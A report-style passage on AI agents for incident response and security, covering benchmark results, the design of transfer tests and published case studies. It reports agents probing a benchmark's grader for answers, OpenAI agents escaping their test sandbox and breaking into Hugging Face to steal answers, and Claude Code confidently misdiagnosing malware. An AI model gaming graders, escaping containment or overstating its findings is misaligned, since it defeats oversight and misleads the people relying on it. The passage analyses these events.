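*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of harness and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks include restoring power to a machine, recovering a damaged database, repairing settings that have drifted apart, and setting up the Ceph storage system across several machines. None of the tasks involves an intruder or a cloud bill, so the benchmark compares different kinds of work only within reliability and administration.

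The average scores ranged from 45.5 to 89.2 out of 100. They include partial credit and give more weight to the checks that agents rarely passed. The table compares some of the combinations on the five recovery tasks and on setting up Ceph, the only deployment task.

| Harness and model | Five recovery tasks | Setting up Ceph | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 100 | 87 | 89.2 |
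| Cursor CLI with Grok 4.5 | 100 | 28 | 84.3 |
| Qoder CLI with Qwen3.8 Max | 100 | 17 | 81.4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 93 | 100 | 80.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 80 | 74 | 77.2 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80 | 9 | 75.5 |

Three combinations had perfect scores on recovery but scored 87, 28 and 17 on Ceph. Fable 5's five-point lead over Grok 4.5 comes almost entirely from Ceph, because the differences between their scores on the other 11 tasks nearly cancel out.

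Across all 18 combinations, the rank correlation between recovery and Ceph scores is about 0.4, where 1 means the two orderings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With so few combinations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. There is only one deployment task, so the results may reflect familiarity with Ceph rather than skill at deploying software.

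The five combinations that used Claude Code averaged 66 on Ceph, compared with 21 for the other 13. The difference could come from the harness or the models, because Gao and colleagues ran Claude Code only with Anthropic's models, and ran those models only in Claude Code. Some of the high scores on the database recovery task may not be genuine, because a review of the agents' commands found 22 that inspected the grading system or looked for its answers, 19 of them during that task.

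Averages and rankings also hide weaknesses that the agents share. All 18 combinations left some clean-up undone after a repair, such as a marker showing that the incident was still open. On the database task, agents had to recover changes from a separate file, and opening the database before copying that file could destroy the changes. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. An agent that made the same mistake at the start of a security investigation could erase an intruder's traces.

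### Similar totals, different strengths

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work in simulated applications, from shopping and travel to banking and office tasks. It tests 22 models on 644 tasks, using the same tool definitions for all of them. Very little of this is operational work, but in 60 of the tasks the agent must choose, schedule or allocate things under constraints, which resembles infrastructure optimisation. In another 200, the agent must carry out one detailed request through a series of tool calls. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the leading models completed.

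| Model | All tasks | Detailed requests | Choosing and scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8 | 69.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 49.7 | 48.5 | 51.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed 39 of the 60 choosing and scheduling tasks, while GLM-5.2 completed only 16. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 scored ten points higher on detailed requests.

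Across all 22 models, the rank correlation between these two kinds of task is about 0.75, so models that do well on one usually do well on the other. Much of that agreement comes from weak models, which do badly at both. Among the eight models with the highest overall scores, the correlation is about −0.6. Selecting models by overall score causes part of this reversal, because when models have similar totals, one that is better at some tasks must be worse at others. But a company choosing an agent usually compares only the best models, and among them a high score on one kind of task may be a poor guide to the other.

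Shen and colleagues also compared four models in ten subject areas. Qwen3.7 Max did best in the area covering IT and the internet, although it had the lowest overall score of the four. The 644 tasks are spread over 90 areas, so the average area has only about seven tasks, and a single task can change an area's score by 14 points. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

In an analysis of errors by Claude Opus 4.7, about 37% came from poor planning and 31% from failures such as giving up early or not reviewing the work. Direct mistakes with tools were much less common. This fits the builders' claim that different jobs depend on some of the same skills, since planning and checking matter in all of them, but the agent evidently didn't do either reliably.

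### What correlated scores prove

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has also found in its analyses of benchmark scores that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The natural explanation is that models differ in some common ability. For a company that wants one model for several jobs, a better model will probably improve all of them.

It doesn't show that an agent adapted to outages keeps its advantage on intrusions. Suppose three models, used with a general harness, solve 20%, 40% and 60% of cases in both jobs. A company then adapts the harness to outages, which adds ten points there and nothing on intrusions:

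| Model | Outages, adapted agent | Intrusions, adapted agent | Intrusions, general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Strong | 70% | 60% | 60% |

The adapted agent's scores on the two jobs are perfectly correlated across models, yet none of the benefit of adapting it has transferred. A seller could truthfully report that its strongest incident agent is also its strongest security agent, even though a customer would do just as well on intrusions with the general harness. Testing for transfer requires changing the harness while keeping the model the same, and the correlation only compares different models.

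A low correlation wouldn't rule out transfer either. One model might know more about networks and another more about databases, so their rankings would differ between tasks, even if a harness that makes them check their conclusions helps both models on every task.

### A fair test

A proper test would use one model, one simulated company and three harnesses: a general baseline, a version of it adapted to outages and a version adapted to security. The model would investigate both outages and intrusions in the same systems with each harness. Testing in both directions matters because adapting the harness to security might help with outages even if the reverse isn't true.

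The three harnesses should have the same access and token limit, and differ only in what their builders added for a particular job, such as instructions, specialised tools and notes from practice cases. Two teams could adapt the harnesses, with equal time and equal numbers of practice cases, then freeze them before seeing the test.

*StarHarness* (2026) develops specialised harnesses for three kinds of business work, including ITBench's root-cause problems, then freezes a harness and tests whether it still helps when used with a different model. Testing transfer between kinds of work would mean keeping both the harness and the model fixed and changing the work instead.

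The request should not reveal the kind of case. If the agent receives only an alert that a server's outgoing traffic has jumped, it has to find out whether the cause is a bad software release or an attacker copying data.

Some cases should have nothing wrong, such as a jump in traffic caused by a successful advertising campaign. An agent that blamed an intruder every time would get full marks on the intrusions, but with equal numbers of outages, intrusions and harmless cases, it would be right only a third of the time, and its false alarms would be obvious. Graders should also check the evidence behind each answer to rule out lucky guesses.

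The agent adapted to outages must first beat the baseline on outages, which Stratus failed to do on SREGym. If it does, researchers can calculate the transfer share from its security score. Including cost work would require a fourth harness and a separate measure of success, because many cost problems have no single correct answer.

### How many cases it needs

Suppose one harness solves 30 of 50 cases and another solves 20 of a different 50. The gap is 20 percentage points, which looks decisive. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of cases for each harness, the usual 95% margin of error is:

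margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

With rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 50 cases each, the margin of error on the gap between the two harnesses is about 19 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 39 points.

The transfer share is even less certain because it divides one gap by another. In the earlier example, the baseline solved 15 of 50 intrusions, the incident agent 20 and the security specialist 25, so the share was one half. By the same formula, the incident agent's true lead over the baseline is between about −9 and 29 percentage points, and the specialist's is between about 1 and 39. These results are consistent with an incident agent that is worse than the baseline or one that is as good as the specialist. Researchers should report both gaps, with their margins, alongside the share.

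If the true success rates were 30% and 40%, a test would need about 350 cases per harness to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 cases, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more.

Giving every harness the same cases can narrow the range for the true gap between two of them. If the better harness solves all 20 cases that the other solves, plus ten more, the range narrows from 1–39 points to about 9–31. If one harness's success on a case is unrelated to the other's, using the same cases makes no difference.

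Repeating each case reduces the effect of luck in a single run, but three attempts at 50 cases provide less evidence than 150 separate cases. Near copies of a case, such as those in Cloud-OpsBench, also provide less evidence than separate cases, because an agent that understands one version of a fault will probably understand the others.

Running the test would be affordable. Testing three harnesses on 350 outages, 350 intrusions and 350 harmless cases would take 3,150 runs. Claude Opus 4.7, the most expensive model when ITBench-AA launched, cost $5.38 a task. At that price, the total would be about $17,000. Preparing the cases would be harder, because researchers would need several times as many distinct intrusions as *LEGION* or *APTInvestBench* contains, all set in the same company as the outages.

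## Reported uses outside the designed purpose

The evidence for unplanned uses consists of cases that companies and engineers have chosen to describe. To judge a case, we need to know what the agent's makers designed it for, what someone asked it to do, how much that person steered it, and who checked the result. Most published accounts leave out at least one of these.

### Microsoft's agent beyond incidents

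Microsoft designed Azure SRE Agent to look after cloud systems and respond to incidents. When it filed a support request for a higher quota, it used an unplanned remedy for the kind of problem it was meant to solve. sanchitmehta mentions no help from a person after the developers' first question. The previous design had no tool for filing such a request and no specialist agent for the Azure service involved. The support team's approval of the higher quota provided an outside check on the result, but sanchitmehta doesn't say whether the deployment then worked.

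By March 2026, the developers had used the agent for jobs further from its purpose. It analysed how many users were abandoning the product and built dashboards that the developers now review weekly. It worked out which releases had needed the most urgent fixes, and it drafted parts of its own Responsible AI review under strict human supervision. It also ran a security analysis and found vulnerabilities in the read path, the code that fetches data.

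These tasks differ from incident response, but sanchitmehta describes each in only about a line. We don't learn how many vulnerabilities the agent found, how serious they were or whether anyone confirmed them. The developers write that they talk to the agent and teach it when it gets stuck, so some of these successes may have needed a lot of help.

One use is reported in more detail than the others and is closer to the agent's designed purpose. Every day, the agent collects the errors that interrupted its own investigations, groups them, traces the most common ones to the code and proposes repairs. Engineers review each repair before accepting it. Over two weeks, the errors fell by more than 80%. The best evidence about this agent therefore comes from the uses closest to its designed purpose.

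Finding vulnerabilities also differs from investigating an intrusion. Suppose a flaw let one customer read another's files. The agent could prove the flaw exists by reading the code and sending a test request. To find out whether anybody had exploited it, the agent would have to search months of requests and separate theft from ordinary use.

### Checking for a known compromise

On 19 March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security weaknesses. Many projects run Trivy automatically through an add-on called trivy-action. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers redirected 75 of the add-on's 76 version labels to malicious code. The code collected passwords and keys. This kind of attack is called a supply-chain compromise because it reaches victims through software they depend on.

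In *Investigating the Trivy Supply Chain Compromise with AI Agents*, Zujkowski describes checking his personal projects with nexus-agents, a tool he had been building to coordinate several AI models. The agents searched his projects for the Trivy add-on and compared each version with the published list of compromised versions. They then checked whether the add-on had run during the attack, looked for known traces of the malicious code, and filed a report on each affected project.

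Five projects used the add-on. Two followed its main branch, which the attackers had not altered. One had not run it since February, and another used a fixed identifier for an earlier, safe version. The fifth had run a compromised version for 53 seconds on 20 March. The agents found no traces of theft, so Zujkowski judged the impact low and did not replace his passwords and keys.

The search is more convincing than this last judgement. One of the traces, an extra repository in the victim's account, appeared only in some thefts, and the malicious code sent what it stole to an outside server. If the add-on ran on a rented machine, as it usually does, clean files on Zujkowski's own computer would show little. His better argument was that the access token the malicious code could access had limited permissions and had since expired, though he mentions no outside check.

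Zujkowski estimates in one place that the work took 20 minutes instead of an hour, and in another that it took under an hour instead of three or four. Both estimates imply a saving of about two-thirds or more, but neither is based on timing the manual work. He says the agents ran the same commands he would have typed himself. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had already published which versions to look for, so this case resembles the set questions about known attacks that agents answer well.

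### A frozen laptop

Five days later, the same attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular Python package. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes a transcript of one of the company's engineers finding it with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Willison (2026), a software developer, identifies the engineer as Callum McMahon.

McMahon's laptop had become very slow, with about 11,000 Python processes running, many of them started by encoded commands. McMahon forced a restart and asked Claude Code to find out what had happened. It examined the shutdown records and replied that the commands were "not malware". Programming tools often encode short programs to avoid problems with punctuation, and Claude Code said that one of its own sessions had probably got stuck in a loop.

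McMahon had photographed the screen and typed in part of the encoded text. Claude Code decoded the fragment and took it as support for the same explanation, although the fragment would have looked the same in malware. When McMahon asked it to keep investigating, it attributed the problem to an update to Cursor, a code editor. A search of the installed packages found the same encoded text in LiteLLM 27 minutes after the investigation began. The malicious file ran whenever Python started and itself started Python again, which explained the thousands of processes.

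The first explanation was a sensible guess, because a developer's own tools freeze a laptop far more often than an unreported attack does. McMahon makes much the same point. But Claude Code was too sure of it. It also said it had found nothing that would let malware survive a restart, though it had checked only the usual places. It later found an empty file that the malware had created for this purpose two minutes before the restart. If McMahon had accepted the first explanation, McMahon would have had no reason to replace the passwords and keys that the malware may have stolen.

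McMahon steered the investigation heavily, supplying the photograph, rejecting part of the early evidence and asking for confirmation. McMahon also had Claude Code download a fresh copy of LiteLLM in an isolated container. That copy contained the same malicious file, so PyPI, the public package index, was distributing it. McMahon reported this to PyPI, which quarantined the package.

Others confirmed the diagnosis. The security company Trend Micro (2026) describes both the malicious code and the bug that crashed victims' machines. BoostSecurity reports that researcher Rami McCarthy also identified the package and published an analysis within hours.

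The clean-up was less successful. Claude Code deleted two copies of the malicious file, but reopening Cursor triggered the package again. Many repairs in Incident-Arena failed in a similar way.

This is the most thoroughly checked case of an agent doing an unplanned job. The task began as a performance problem and became a security investigation, and the agent used the same tools and much the same reasoning throughout. But Claude Code had not been adapted to incident response, so it is a baseline under the measure of transfer used earlier. The case is some evidence that a general model can work across these jobs, but it gives no reason to think that an agent built for outages would have done better.

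### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face then had to investigate what the agents had done.

Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents reconstructed the sequence of the attack, listed the passwords and keys it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It gives no timed comparison, but reading that many events by hand would be slow. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

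Part of the work was deciphering data the intruders had hidden. They had compressed it, split it into pieces and scrambled it using XOR, which flips each bit wherever a key contains a 1. Applying the same key again restores the original. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, to recover the method and a key that had leaked into the logs. A plain search had found only a quarter of the secrets the team eventually recovered.

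Deciphering suits an agent because the result is easy to check, since only the right key produces readable text. There is no such test for whether a strange program is a decoy. Rob Lee, a former research chief at SANS, a security training organisation, writes that the evidence contained code from the hacking test that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. Because Hugging Face could not tell the test code from real rootkits, it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, so it did not have to rely on the analysis for those machines.

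The case is only partly an unplanned use. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose model, but Hugging Face set up the analysis agents for this investigation rather than repurposing agents built for outages. It is also unclear how much the staff directed the agents. The security team shut down the vulnerable component and cut off network access. A Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the model helped contain the attack quickly, but ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the company mostly used the model to investigate afterwards.

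Hugging Face also had a system that was designed to detect intrusions but did not do the job well. A language model in the system connected the warning signs, but the system underestimated their seriousness and did not page the engineer on call, so the company lost time.

Hugging Face used ordinary records to check some of its most important conclusions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that network records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and that published software still matched its expected digital fingerprints. At that point, nobody outside the company had confirmed the full reconstruction. In August, OpenAI published its own reconstruction after asking the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published another. These reports are good evidence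 about the attack, but they don't measure how many mistakes Hugging Face's agents made.

### When a provider's rules stop the work

Hugging Face tried commercial models before using GLM-5.2. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". An investigator needs to show a model the intruder's commands and malicious programs and ask what they do. An attacker trying to improve those programs might ask the same thing, and the safeguards could not distinguish between the two.

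GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, where no provider could block a request. This also avoided sending the stolen passwords and keys outside the company.

Whether a model was allowed to do the work seems to have mattered more than how capable it was. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before the attack. Fable was newer and probably more capable, but Anthropic did not allow it to do the work.

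If refusals are unrelated to how hard a request is, the share of the work a model completes is:

share completed = share of requests allowed × success rate on allowed requests

In an invented example, a strong model accepts only 40% of requests and succeeds on 90% of those, so it completes 36% of the work. A weaker model accepts every request and completes 70%. The gap may be wider in practice because the refused requests are likely to include the attacker's own code, which is often the most important evidence.

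An incident-response agent may not run into a refusal from its underlying model until it investigates its first break-in, because the logs from a fault such as a slow payment service contain no malware. Switching to another model would avoid the refusal, but the company would then be relying on a combination of agent and model that it had never tested.

Lee therefore recommends testing an open-weight model before an attack instead of planning to ask a provider for an exception. He helped write a post-mortem of the incident that makes the same recommendation, so he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm. Hugging Face's trouble may not be unusual. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that its writer's team recently had a similar experience with closed models, which only the provider can run.

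Providers have reasons for refusing. In recent attacks, intruders tricked models by claiming to do defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The technology news site The Stack quotes Anthropic as admitting in June that it deliberately set its safeguards to block some "likely benign" requests. Looser safeguards would have helped Hugging Face, but probably some attackers too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help write programs that exploit security flaws.

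One compromise is to give defenders more access once the provider knows who they are. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI said it had added the company to its trusted access programme and was helping it use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. CNA quotes an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who argues for this kind of controlled access instead of removing the safeguards. It should help companies that join before an attack, but Hugging Face joined after finishing much of its investigation, so the access came too late to help much with this attack.

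### Cases nobody publishes

Engineers are more likely to report that an agent caught an attack than that it spent an afternoon on a wrong theory. We know about Claude Code's early mistakes in the LiteLLM investigation mainly because the investigation ended well. Those who published these cases also had something to gain. Microsoft sells its agent, Zujkowski was building his, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

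Readers can learn little about an agent's reliability from a collection of successes, because people may publish successes more often than failures. If people published 5% of their successes and 0.1% of their failures, to use invented figures, a success would be 50 times as likely to be published as a failure.

| Attempts | True success rate | Successes published | Failures published |
|---|---|---|---|
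| 1,000 | 60% | 30 | 0.4 on average |
| 6,000 | 10% | 30 | 5.4 on average |

Two agents could each have 30 published successes even though one works most of the time and the other hardly ever does. A few extra published failures might reveal the second agent's lower success rate, but only if readers knew how often people publish failures. Nobody has counted the attempts to use agents outside their designed purpose, so the true success rate could be close to either agent's.

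A well-checked success establishes that the use is possible, at least with that model, access and person in charge. The LiteLLM case shows that an agent made for writing software can help uncover a new attack. That could reasonably have been doubted before, and unpublished failures wouldn't make it false. But a company can't infer from the case whether the next investigation will succeed, or whether it would succeed with a less persistent engineer.

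The cases also don't match the sellers' claim well. The investigations of real attacks used general agents or agents set up for that work. Azure SRE Agent is the only one of these agents designed for incident response, and its published security work is a single unverified line about vulnerabilities. A customer's account of using a reliability agent on a real intrusion, with an outside investigator checking the result, would be much more relevant.

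Companies that run these agents could also supply the missing total. sanchitmehta writes that when Azure SRE Agent was handling about ten thousand investigations a week, engineers could review only fifty, and chose from the lower-scoring ones. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of the success rate. If they drew fifty requests at random from those outside incident response and had someone else check the answers, they could estimate the success rate for those requests to within about 14 percentage points.
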